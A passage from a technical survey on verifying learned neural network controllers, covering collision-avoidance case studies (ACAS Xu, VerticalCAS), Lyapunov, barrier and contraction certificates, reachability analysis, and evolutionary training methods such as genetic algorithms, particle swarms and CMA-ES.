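If no states remain for any piece, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches the start of an encounter, the program replays that encounter with the original networks and without rounding. If the replay is safe, the program searches again with finer rounding.

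The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship, and the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but too late. A longer range might fix this. In a second, more worrying case, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the jump in value probably disrupted the calculation.

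Random testing rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, they found about one per 20 million encounters. The ownship never flew faster than 453 feet per second in the simulated collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounding is safe for part of the range, when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and required 3.7 million cases. It doesn't cover the original networks, so an aircraft would have to fly with the rounding included for the proof to apply. Bak and Tran see this as a possible route to certification, since a network with rounded inputs is in effect a large lookup table.

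The collisions show that this early prototype was unsafe, but not that compression was the cause. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the original table, which might also fail in some of them, particularly where the intruder appears too late. If it does, even a perfect copy would be unsafe, because an error bound can only carry over a guarantee that the reference law already has.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

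Katz and colleagues (not the Katz of Reluplex) compare a network with its table in the closed loop. They study VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the part of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. Each of its networks has five layers of 25 units and scores nine advisories.

They assume that the aircraft accelerate at random, with known probabilities. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or hold its vertical speed. The ownship reacts one second late, and after most advisories it has a 20% chance of accelerating in the wrong direction.

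The method divides the states into cells, and a verification tool finds every advisory that the network could issue somewhere in each cell. The program makes the cells small near the borders between advisories and leaves them large elsewhere. It then bounds the probability P(c) of an eventual near collision from cell c:

P(c) = max over possible advisories a of Σᵢ pᵢ · (largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach)

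Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as a strong upward acceleration after advisory a. Suppose the outcomes of "climb" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they can reach have collision probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.4. The sum is 0.12. If the network could also issue "descend" in this cell, with a sum of 0.05, the bound would still be 0.12, the larger of the two. The bound holds whichever advisory the network issues, so it doesn't depend on how accurate the scores are.

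The bound can be too pessimistic to be useful. In a simplified version with a fixed intruder speed, the first attempt gave an upper bound of 1 on the collision probability. Splitting the cells where the outcomes differ most reduced the bound to 0.027. For the full system, the probability of a near collision is at most 6.05% from any state with 40 seconds to go, and at most 4.73% if both aircraft start in level flight. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

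The 6% chance of a near collision is an upper limit for the worst starting state, with a pilot who often does the wrong thing, so it is less alarming than an estimate of 6% would be. The table's estimated probabilities were only slightly lower than the network's bounds, which suggests that compression reduced safety only slightly here. However, the guarantee depends on the assumed probabilities, so it does not cover an intruder that manoeuvres differently or a pilot who reacts after five seconds.

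### Proving that every command stays inside a safe envelope

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists which commands are allowed in each state, instead of comparing the network with a reference law. Differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine program steps with differential equations, lets one prove that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system safe forever.

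In a simplified version of their cruise-control example, a car closes in at speed v on another car that is a distance p ahead and drives at a constant speed. If the rear car can brake at a rate B, it can avoid a crash as long as p > v²/(2B). The envelope always allows full braking, but it allows the car to hold its speed until the next decision, T seconds later, only if p − vT > v²/(2B). With v = 10 metres per second, B = 5 metres per second squared and T = 1 second, the car may hold its speed if the gap is more than 20 metres and has to brake if it is between 10 and 20. Every allowed command leaves enough room to brake at the next decision, so the cars never collide.

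The remaining step is to prove that the envelope allows the network's command in every state with p > v²/(2B). This property concerns a single evaluation of the network, so a network verifier can check it without simulating any motion. The network may differ from any earlier controller by any amount, and it may choose from a list of actions, as long as the envelope allows each choice.

Such conditions contain squares and products, but standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curved conditions between linear pieces and pass the resulting queries to a verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, an exact polynomial solver decides whether the surrounding region, where the network is linear, contains a real violation. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

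They applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance with six layers of 45 units, using an envelope that Jeannin and co-authors had already proved safe. The analysis covers intruders in level flight, altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. There is one network for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
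|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Six advisories to climb or descend | All unsafe | 3.7–5.5 h each | 5,259–49,428 each |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then switches to a descent at the same rate. A near collision follows six seconds later. Such cases are compatible with Katz and colleagues' low probabilities for a similar system, because a network can be safe in nearly all random encounters and still give dangerous advisories in thousands of small regions.

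The two "safe" results don't cover every case. Like Jeannin and co-authors, Teuber and colleagues ignore the advisory "clear of conflict", so the proof doesn't rule out a collision after the system wrongly reports no danger. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks too.

The method also requires an envelope that has been proven safe. Proving one safe for aircraft took separate research, and most machines don't have one. Where one exists, a failed proof is still useful because engineers can use the complete list of unsafe regions to decide where to retrain the network or switch to a backup controller.

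## How are stability and safety proved for a learned controller?

Consider a system that drifts away from its target unless something steers it, ẋ = x + u, where x is the deviation from the target and u is the command. The law u = −2x stabilises it. A network that imitates this law issues the command u = −2x + e(x), where e is its error, so the closed loop is

ẋ = −x + e(x)

If a certificate shows only that |e(x)| ≤ 0.05, the state will settle within 0.05 of the target but may never reach it. If it shows that |e(x)| ≤ 0.5|x|, the state converges to the target, because its distance from the target at time t is at most |x(0)|exp(−t/2).

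As in the discrete-time loop, a uniform error bound is too weak near an equilibrium, a state in which the system can rest. One remedy is to correct the network so that e(0) = 0 and then bound the slope of the error. If e has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the second bound follows. Another remedy, used in most recent work, is to prove stability directly from the network's weights and the system's equations, without comparing the network to a reference law.

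The proof must also identify a set of starting states from which the controller brings the system to the target. The full set of such states is called the region of attraction. Suppose the motor can only deliver commands between −1 and 1. Without any network error, the command is then −1 for every x above 0.5, and ẋ = x − 1. From x = 0.9 the state still returns to the target, but from x = 1.1 it runs away. The region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1. For a system with several state variables, there is usually no way to write this region down exactly, so the goal is to find as large a subset of it as possible.

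### Reachable sets

The most direct proof follows all possible trajectories at once:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue in that box.
3. Bound the states that the system can reach in the next time step under those commands.
4. Enclose these states in a new set and repeat.

If no computed reachable set contains an unsafe state, every trajectory from the starting box is safe up to the last step. In continuous time, the program must also enclose the states between steps. Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu computed the sets backwards from the collision states.

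The enclosures tend to grow even if the true set shrinks. With time steps of 0.1 and no limit on the command, a simple discrete version of the example updates x to x + 0.1(x + u), which equals 0.9x when u = −2x. The true set therefore shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.9, 0.9] in one step. If the program bounds x and u separately, it allows x = 1 together with u = 2, a command that the controller issues only at x = −1, and the enclosure grows to [−1.3, 1.3]. After ten steps the enclosure is about [−13.8, 13.8], while the true set is about [−0.35, 0.35].

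In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this by giving the verifier the controller and the system's equations as a single expression. The verifier can then use linear bounds that include the command's dependence on the state. In this example, the bounds give exactly 0.9x.

The enclosure also grows because of its shape. If the system rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide. After eight such steps, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set, which has stayed the same size. Sets with slanted sides or curved edges, such as zonotopes and Taylor models, fit better but take longer to compute. Splitting the starting box also helps, but the number of pieces increases quickly with the number of state variables.

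This proof assumes that the equations of motion are known, at least up to a bounded disturbance, and that the system starts in the chosen box. It normally covers a fixed length of time, but if the set of reachable states at some step fits inside the starting box, as [−0.9, 0.9] fits inside [−1, 1], the same proof applies again from that step and the guarantee lasts forever. The annual ARCH competition compares tools for this kind of analysis and has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019.

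### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity from the proofs for adaptive control, lets us prove stability without following trajectories. Here V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the system moves. For the example with the limited motor, V(x) = x² works because its rate of change, 2xẋ, is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1.

It isn't enough for V to decrease throughout some box, because a trajectory can leave the box while V is still falling. One of the test systems of Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, shows how badly this can go:

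dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Every trajectory of this system eventually settles at zero, but the one that starts at the corner (10, 10) of the domain [−10, 10] × [−10, 10] first climbs to an x₁ of about 8,100. Showing that a function decreases everywhere in the square proves nothing about this trajectory after it leaves the square.

The usual solution is a sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some level ρ. If this set lies inside the box, a trajectory that starts in it can't leave, because V would have to rise to ρ first. The set is then a certified part of the region of attraction. Yarbrough and colleagues check the Lyapunov conditions over the whole box and describe all of it as certified. But without a proof that trajectories stay in the box, only a sublevel set inside it is proved to be part of the region of attraction.

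Network verifiers accept boxes as input domains, while sublevel sets usually have curved edges. Li and colleagues get round this by rewriting the problem. Let g(x) be the next state of a discrete-time system. For every x in the box B, at least one of these statements has to be true:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in B

Here κ > 0 sets how fast V must fall. The first statement exempts states outside the sublevel set. For the limited motor with time steps of 0.1, no proof can show that V decreases throughout [−2, 2], because the controller can't recover from x = 1.1. With ρ = 0.9 and κ = 0.01, the combined condition holds throughout [−2, 2] and certifies all starting states with |x| < 0.949.

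In continuous time, the condition contains the gradient of V, which the verifier can bound like any other expression. The verifier must also check that the system does not move outwards wherever the sublevel set touches the edge of the box.

### The gap around the target

Close to the target, V and its rate of decrease are both nearly zero, so even slight looseness in the verifier's bounds is larger than the decrease the verifier has to prove. Tools therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the proof. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, the radius of this neighbourhood is 10⁻⁶ for their own program, about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL and about 10⁻² for LyZNet.

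As with a uniform error bound, the state gets close to the target but may not settle exactly there. For most machines, a gap of 10⁻⁶ doesn't matter in practice because sensors are less precise than that. An engineer who needs to prove convergence to the target itself can often do so with a separate proof for the region near it. The system is almost linear there, so a quadratic Lyapunov function and a bound on the remaining curvature can prove convergence within a small ball that contains the gap.

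### Including the approximation error

A Lyapunov proof can also take account of a certified error bound. Li and colleagues give a condition for any bounded disturbance w, which may be an error in the command:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

Suppose ψ(w) never exceeds ν, and ν ≤ κρ. If V(x) ≤ ρ, then the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. As long as the next state also stays in the box, a system that starts in the sublevel set never leaves it.

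Take the loop xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + eₖ with |eₖ| ≤ 0.05, for which adding up the errors gave a long-run deviation of at most 0.5. With V(x) = x²,

(0.9x + e)² ≤ 0.9x² + 10e²

so κ = 0.1 and ν = 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. The smallest possible ρ is 0.25, which again corresponds to a deviation of 0.5. Adding up errors works only for simple loops, but a verifier can check the Lyapunov condition for nonlinear ones.

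### Barrier certificates

Sometimes the goal is only to keep the system out of trouble, whether or not it settles anywhere. A barrier certificate for this purpose is a function h that is positive in the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The verifier has to prove, for some α > 0 and every state with h(x) ≥ 0, that

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

The value of h may fall inside the safe set, but the maximum rate at which it may fall shrinks as the state approaches the edge and reaches zero there. A system that starts anywhere in the safe set therefore never leaves it. The proof again assumes that the system's equations are known.

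Suppose the system with the limited motor has to stay within 0.9 of its target, so h(x) = 0.81 − x². At x = 0.9 the command is −1 and ẋ = −0.1, so the state moves inward and h rises. If the command is off by at most 0.05, ẋ is still no higher than −0.05, and the state still moves inward. A uniform error bound is therefore enough for this kind of safety if it is smaller than the margin at the edge, which is 0.1 here. But no barrier certificate can show that the state stays within 1.1 of the target, because from 1.05 the motor is too weak to bring it back.

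A control barrier function only requires that at least one permitted command satisfies the inequality in each state. If the command enters the equations linearly, the verifier needs to check only the extreme commands, which are −1 and 1 in the example. This doesn't prove that the network chooses a safe command, so the engineer has to add a filter that overrides the network when necessary, much as a backup controller does for the control envelopes of Teuber and colleagues.

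### Contraction

A Lyapunov function normally proves convergence to a single target, but a drone may have to follow a different path on every flight. Contraction means that any two trajectories of the system approach each other, so if one is the planned path, the drone converges to it.

In the loop ẋ = −x + e(x), the distance between two nearby trajectories changes at a rate of −1 + e′(x) times its current size. If the slope e′(x) never exceeds 0.5, the distance shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least 0.5, regardless of the size of the error. For example, a constant error of 0.05 only moves the point to which the trajectories converge.

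With several states, trajectories may move apart in ordinary distance before they come together. The proof therefore measures distance with a metric M(x), a matrix that weights the directions differently at each state. For a system ẋ = f(x), the trajectories approach each other at rate c if the matrix

M(∂f/∂x) + (∂f/∂x)ᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. Here ∂f/∂x contains the slopes of f, and Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory.

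The difficulty for a verifier is that M appears four times. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, show the effect for a system with one state. They write M = θ² and give ranges for each quantity: θ between 0.5 and 1, its rate of change θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and the slope J of the system between −1 and 1. With c = 0.5, interval arithmetic on

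2θ²J + 2θθ̇ + 2cθ²

gives [−5.75, 1.5], which doesn't prove contraction. The same expression with the common factor taken out,

2θ(θ̇ + θ(J + c))

gives [−5, 0], which does. They use a similar rearrangement for matrices.

The program then has an interval for every entry of a matrix and must show that every matrix within these intervals satisfies the condition. A system with ten states has a 10 × 10 matrix, so checking every combination of interval endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, checks. A theorem by Rohn reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

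### Learn, search, retrain

So far V, h and M have been given. For a learned controller, engineers usually train a second network to provide them, and often train it together with the controller.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a typical procedure:

1. Linearise the system around its target, calculate the best linear controller and train the network to imitate it.
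2. Train the Lyapunov network for this controller.
3. Train both networks together on sampled states and on states where a gradient search finds that V fails to decrease.
4. Pass both networks to a verifier. If it finds counterexamples, add them to the training data and return to step 3.

The loss for the decrease condition is max(0, V(next state) − V(x) + δ), where δ is a safety margin. The first step matters because joint training from random weights often fails to converge.

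The verifier's work is easier if the network's structure already guarantees some of the conditions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested several such structures, including the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet:

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

The network G stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν, both positive. V is therefore zero at the target and positive everywhere else for any weights, so the verifier only has to check the decrease condition.

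They compared the PLNet with a plain quadratic function on two systems with two states each, an inverted pendulum and a car that follows a circular path. The controllers had 177 parameters and the PLNet had 342. The areas below are averages over five training runs, in the units of the two states:

| | Pendulum, PLNet | Pendulum, quadratic | Car, PLNet | Car, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the training box | 576 | 576 | 36 | 36 |
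| Certified region of attraction | 132 | 60 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| After expanding the box | 821 | 324 | 24.2 | 55.8 |
| Total time | 259 s | 159 s | 156 s | 73 s |

The program expands the box without retraining by verifying successive rings around it until one fails verification. A larger box can contain a larger sublevel set.

The PLNet clearly did better than the quadratic function on the pendulum. On the car it was only slightly ahead within the training box, and after expansion the quadratic function certified more than twice the area in half the time. A quadratic function is therefore worth trying before training a Lyapunov network. Across all the structures, every training run produced a certificate except one of the five with a convex network on the pendulum.

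The certified region of attraction also covered only 23% of the pendulum's training box, even though the PLNet's decrease condition held throughout the box except for a small gap at the target. If G stretches distances more evenly, V's sublevel sets are rounder and fill more of the box. In a single run with ν/μ = 2 instead of 4, the expanded region had an area of 1,511.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

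Training on counterexamples corrects a network only at individual states. Suppose V falls by at least 0.01 everywhere in a small box, but the verifier can prove only that V rises by at most 0.02. A search for counterexamples finds none, so training leaves the network unchanged, and the verifier has to split the box again and again.

Certified training uses the verifier's bound, here 0.02, as the loss. The bound consists of sums and products of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. Li and colleagues' version divides the domain into boxes, adds up the violations that the bounds allow in each box, and splits any box whose violations training can't remove. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, verifying the resulting network took a fifth as long as verifying one trained on counterexamples. This is only one comparison, but the reason for the speed-up applies to other systems too.

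Harapanahalli and colleagues used the same idea for contraction. Their quadrotor has ten states: position, velocity, thrust and three angles. The controller and the metric are separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. Training started on a region with sides 1% as long as the final ones. A loss of zero proves contraction for the current region, so the program enlarged the region slightly each time the loss reached zero. Training reached the full region after 10,479 steps and 644 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

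The final region includes positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. To follow a planned path, the controller evaluates its network at the actual and planned states and adds the difference between the two outputs to the planned command.

This is a large region for ten states, but the guarantee for an actual flight is much narrower. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that trajectories approach each other inside the region, but not that they stay in it. They also don't limit the commands. Under the metric, the ordinary distance between the drone and its path could grow to as much as √50, or about 7, times its initial value. The proved convergence rate is 0.1 per second, so the distance is certain to be below its starting value only after about 20 seconds.

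They suggest keeping the drone in the region by leaving enough room around the planned path for this temporary growth. On a path with level flight, the limit of 22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radians, leaves a ball of radius 0.39 around the planned state. Dividing by 7 gives 0.056, so if everything else matches the plan, the drone may start only about 5.6 centimetres from the path. A more precise calculation of the metric's distances might allow a larger distance. In simulations, drones that started at random throughout the region converged to the path, although some left the region on the way, so the controller is probably much better than this part of the proof can show.

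### Exact checks with Hyperlyve

Yarbrough and colleagues use a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function and take advantage of its flat facets. Their program, Hyperlyve, lists all the regions of the domain on which V is linear, by starting in one region and crossing its faces into the neighbouring ones. It then makes two checks in each region:

- **Is V positive?** A linear function on a region with flat sides has its minimum at a corner, so the program only has to evaluate V at the corners.
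- **Does V decrease?** The gradient of V is constant in the region, so only the system's equations are still nonlinear. The program bounds the rate of change with linear bounds and branch and bound.

The network V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, is the simplest example. For the system with the limited motor and the domain [−0.9, 0.9], V has two regions that meet at the target. Its values at the corners are 0.9, 0 and 0.9. In the right-hand region the gradient is 1, so V changes at the rate ẋ, which is negative for every x between 0 and 0.9. The left-hand region is the mirror image.

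This approach depends on the number of regions, which is usually far below the number of conceivable on-off patterns. In the domain Yarbrough and colleagues tested, an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden units had 39,835 regions, and Hyperlyve listed them in eight seconds. A network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units had 6.4 million regions, which took 16 minutes to list on a 64-core processor.

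They also prove that checking whether V is positive and checking whether it decreases are both co-NP-complete. A short counterexample can therefore refute any wrong candidate, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every correct one, and most computer scientists believe it is impossible. The result for the decrease condition follows from the known hardness of deciding whether a quadratic function is negative throughout a region with flat sides. The argument assumes that one can test a proposed counterexample exactly and quickly, which is clearly true for polynomial equations but less clearly for equations with sines.

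Like the hardness result for network verification, this concerns only the worst case as problems grow, and Hyperlyve can still certify small networks:

| System | States | Controller | Layers of V | Regions | Time to learn and certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 units | 8, 8 | 37 | 11 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | None | 24, 24 | 10,868 | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 units | 14, 14, 14 | 3,010 | 53 min |
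| Epidemic in a network | 10 | None | 8, 8, 8 | 107 | 77 s |

The ten-state system is an epidemic model that settles without a controller, so the result is less relevant to control than it looks. The robot arm is the hardest system with a learned controller. Its domain allows each joint to be up to 22.5 degrees from its target.

Hyperlyve returns a counterexample from every region that violates a condition, which helps with retraining. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds, while a tool that stops at the first counterexample would return only one for that round of training.

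### How hard are Lyapunov proofs for general verifiers?

The perfect scores of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on LSNC-ReLU, the Lyapunov benchmark of the 2026 verification competition, might suggest that such proofs are now routine. The experiments of Yarbrough and colleagues are a useful counterweight. They gave the same two tools a finished Lyapunov function, the controller and the equations as a single problem, with a limit of one hour:

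| System | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143 s |
| Epidemic, 5 states | 140 s | over 1 hour | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic, 7 to 10 states | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 s |

The general tools have to bound V and the equations together over large boxes, where the bounds are loose, whereas Hyperlyve deals with the creases of V first. The general tools can also be slow to find errors. On a nearly correct candidate for the robot arm, Hyperlyve found the first counterexample in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck didn't find one within the hour.

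The comparison somewhat favours Hyperlyve, because its developers ran the tests and used Lyapunov functions from their own training loop. α,β-CROWN might have performed better on networks from certified training, which directly reduces the bounds it computes. Still, the comparison shows that a verifier's success on a benchmark of Lyapunov problems is a poor guide to its running time on a new one. That time can range from seconds to hours depending on how the engineer trains V and states the problem.

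These certificates for particular systems assume that the equations are exact and that the controller measures every state without error. The proof for the robot arm, for example, assumes links of 0.8 and 2.3 kilograms and a constant torque that exactly balances their weight. If the arm picks up a load, this torque is too small, the resting position shifts, and the certificate no longer applies. An engineer could cover a limited range of loads by proving the condition for bounded disturbances over that range, but this would guarantee only that the arm settles near its target.

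## How does evolutionary training change accuracy and success rates?

Evolutionary training creates many candidate networks, scores them and uses the best ones to create the next batch. Unlike gradient descent, which calculates how a network's loss changes with each weight, it needs only a score for each network. The score can be anything a program can compute, such as how often a simulated robot falls over.

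*Metaheuristic Design of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Ojha, Abraham and Snášel, 2017) gives the usual reason for training networks with evolutionary methods. Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, where every small change makes the network worse even though a better network exists elsewhere. Evolutionary methods can also choose the number of units or the type of activation, which have no gradient.

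### Genetic algorithms, particle swarms and CMA-ES

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, each of them a list of numbers such as weights. Every generation has four steps:

1. Score each candidate.
2. Choose parents, favouring those with better scores.
3. Build each child by taking some numbers from one parent and the rest from another.
4. Change a few of the child's numbers at random.

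Step 3 can go wrong with neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the list but not the function. If one parent lists units A and B and the other lists B and A, their child can inherit A twice and lose B.

Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates, called particles, through the space of possible parameters. For each particle, the program records its position x, its velocity v and the best position p it has visited. It also records the best position g that any particle has visited. At each step it calculates

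v ← ωv + a(p − x) + b(g − x), then x ← x + v

The factor ω slows the particle down, and a and b are random. If ω, a and b all equal 0.7, a particle at x = 2 with v = 0.5, p = 1.5 and g = 1 gets a new velocity of 0.35 − 0.35 − 0.7 = −0.7 and moves to 1.3.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and ranks them by score. It then moves the distribution's centre to a weighted average of the better half and stretches the distribution in the directions where the good candidates lay. The distribution widens when the centre keeps moving the same way and narrows when successive moves cancel out. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so the score can have kinks and jumps. Describing the distribution's shape takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers for n parameters, or 500,500 for a network with 1,000 parameters, so the full method suits small networks.

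When a useful gradient exists, using it takes much less computation than evolutionary training. Backpropagation calculates the slope for every parameter in about the time of a few network evaluations. Estimating all these slopes from scores takes at least one extra evaluation per parameter, which is at least 1,249 for a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output.

### Evolving a radial basis function network

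RBF networks allow a shortcut. Sánchez (2002), in *Searching for a solution to the automatic RBF network design problem*, defines the task as choosing the number of units, their centres and widths, and the output weights. For given units, the output is linear in the weights, so a standard least-squares routine finds the best weights exactly. The usual hybrid therefore works like this:

1. The evolutionary algorithm proposes a set of units with their centres and widths.
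2. Least squares supplies the output weights.
3. The program scores the finished network on data that it did not use in step 2.
4. The scores determine the next generation.

For 20 units and four inputs, the algorithm searches over 80 centre coordinates and 20 widths, but not over the 20 weights. It evaluates each candidate with the best possible weights for that candidate, so it never rejects a good set of centres because of poorly chosen weights.

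Step 3 needs separate data because an extra unit can never increase the least-squares error on the data that determine the weights. With the same data in both steps, the networks would tend to keep growing. Sánchez cites a bound on the average squared error for m units, n inputs and N samples, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

O(1/m) + O(√((nm ln(mN) − ln δ)/N))

The first term falls as m grows and the second rises, so the best number of units lies somewhere in between.

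Least squares minimises the average squared error, but a certificate concerns the largest error. A linear program can replace least squares in step 2 to find the weights that give the smallest t with |yᵢ − N(xᵢ)| ≤ t at every data point. The evolutionary part stays the same. Like any test result, t does not bound the error at inputs between the data points.

### Accuracy on function approximation

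A fair comparison would train the same network with and without evolution, give both methods the same computing time, and repeat the experiment often enough to show how much the results vary. Two older studies of hybrids fall well short of this standard.

In *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Castillo, Arenas and colleagues approximate the function exp(−5x) sin(2πx) on [0, 1]. A genetic algorithm chooses the initial weights, the size of the hidden layer and the learning settings, and gradient training refines each candidate. In the Lamarckian version, the refined weights go back into the population. In the Baldwinian version, refinement affects only the score, and children inherit the original weights.

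The Lamarckian networks had an average error of 0.09 with 18 parameters, and the Baldwinian networks had 0.086 with 85. Error here is the root mean squared error divided by the function's standard deviation. A run could score up to 60,000 networks, each trained with up to 200 gradient passes, which is a lot of computation for a function of one variable.

Castillo and colleagues compare these errors with 0.125 for a fuzzy-logic system from another paper, not with a network trained by gradients alone. They do report gradient-only training on a different task, classifying types of glass, where it misclassified 33% of the samples, compared with 32% and 31% for the two hybrids. The spreads were 2 to 5 percentage points, so these results show no clear difference.

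*Hierarchical Learning Algorithm for the Beta Basis Function Neural Network* (Dhahri and Alimi, 2012) trains a network whose units are bump-shaped functions, each exactly zero outside an interval. A genetic algorithm can add and remove units, and gradient descent then adjusts the result. On one function of a single variable, with 50 candidates and 100 generations, this hybrid had a training error of 0.0068 with eight units, compared with 0.073 with 14 units for an earlier genetic algorithm. The hybrid's error on 126 separate test points was 0.0069, so it had not just memorised the training data.

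Neither paper states the number of runs, and both measure average rather than worst-case error. Dhahri and Alimi's result also suggests that a genetic algorithm benefits from gradients, but it doesn't show that evolution outperforms gradient-based training. These results give no good reason to give up gradient descent when the error measure is smooth and the network is fixed. Evolution is more useful for choosing the network's structure.

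### A genetic algorithm that beat gradient descent

*Genetic algorithm vs. gradient descent for training a neural network architecture* (Boukhari, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compares networks trained by each method to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a standard toy problem. Balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of each class classified correctly, averaged over the classes, was 100% with the genetic algorithm and 83% with gradient descent.

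The network, DEBI-NN, places its neurons in three-dimensional space and calculates each weight from the distance between two neurons, so moving one neuron changes all of its weights at once. During gradient training, each connection pulls the neuron in its own direction, and the algorithm has to average these conflicting moves. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent easily separate noise-free crescents, so the 83% result is specific to DEBI-NN.

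The two methods also had very different training budgets. The best genetic run evaluated 25 million networks, with a population of 5,000 over 5,000 generations, while the best gradient run made 250 passes through the data. Boukhari and colleagues chose the best settings for each method by their test results, which inflates both accuracies. Across all the settings they tried, median accuracy was 83% for the genetic algorithm and 80% for gradient descent, a much smaller gap than between the best runs.

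On three medical datasets, the genetic algorithm's best result was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than gradient descent's. The smallest gap was on a lymphoma dataset with only 44 test patients. Boukhari and colleagues limit their conclusion to DEBI-NN, these datasets and their own version of gradient descent, which is newer and less refined than their genetic algorithm.

All of these are classification tasks, so their results give no error bound for a function. A perfect test score also doesn't guarantee low error across the input space. On the toy problem, the genetic algorithm's network classified all 200 test points correctly but misclassified 17% of the input space by area, according to the paper's measurement.

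### Particle swarms and inverse control

An inverse controller is a network trained to compute the command that will take a system from its present state to the desired next one. In *An Inverse Neural Controller Based on the Applicability Domain*, Alexandridis, Stogiannos and colleagues (2018) build such controllers from RBF networks for a real electric motor and a simulated inverted pendulum.

A particle swarm chooses how many intervals to divide each input into, from 4 to 40. For each division, a fast algorithm goes through the data once and picks a few points of the resulting grid as centres. The distances between centres determine the widths, and linear regression gives the weights. The pendulum network has four inputs, so there are 37⁴, or about 1.9 million, possible divisions. The best one found has 1.8 million grid points, of which the algorithm picked 189 as centres.

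On held-back data, the pendulum network explained 98% of the variance in the command and the motor network 93%. The second figure means that the typical error is still about a quarter of the command's standard deviation. (The paper also gives a root mean squared error of 9.7 for the motor, but this can't be in volts. The voltages were spread evenly between −15 and 15, so a constant guess of zero would have an error of only 8.7.)

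The accuracy of the network turned out to be only part of what determines how well it controls the motor:

| Mean tracking error | Network alone | Network with safeguards | Conventional PID controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 0.595 | 0.262 | 0.461 |
| Pendulum | 0.315 | 0.270 | 0.500 |
| Pendulum, cart mass doubled | 0.891 | 0.320 | 0.558 |

The two safeguards leave the weights unchanged. One limits each requested change so that the network's inputs stay close to its training data, and the other corrects the next request for the latest error. Without them, the swarm-trained network did worse than the conventional controller on the motor. Alexandridis and colleagues did not train the same networks by another method, so the experiment does not show what swarm training contributed.

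They also prove that the controller is stable, in the sense that the system's state stays bounded, for any system whose state stays bounded under every bounded command. This follows because a Gaussian unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the command can never exceed Σ|wᵢ|. The motor is such a system because friction limits its speed, but the pendulum is not, since a constant push accelerates its frictionless cart without limit. Even for the motor, the theorem doesn't show that the speed gets close to its target.

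### Two meanings of "success rate"

For controllers, papers often report a success rate instead of an error. The rate may be the share of training runs that produce an acceptable controller, or the share of test episodes that one finished controller completes.

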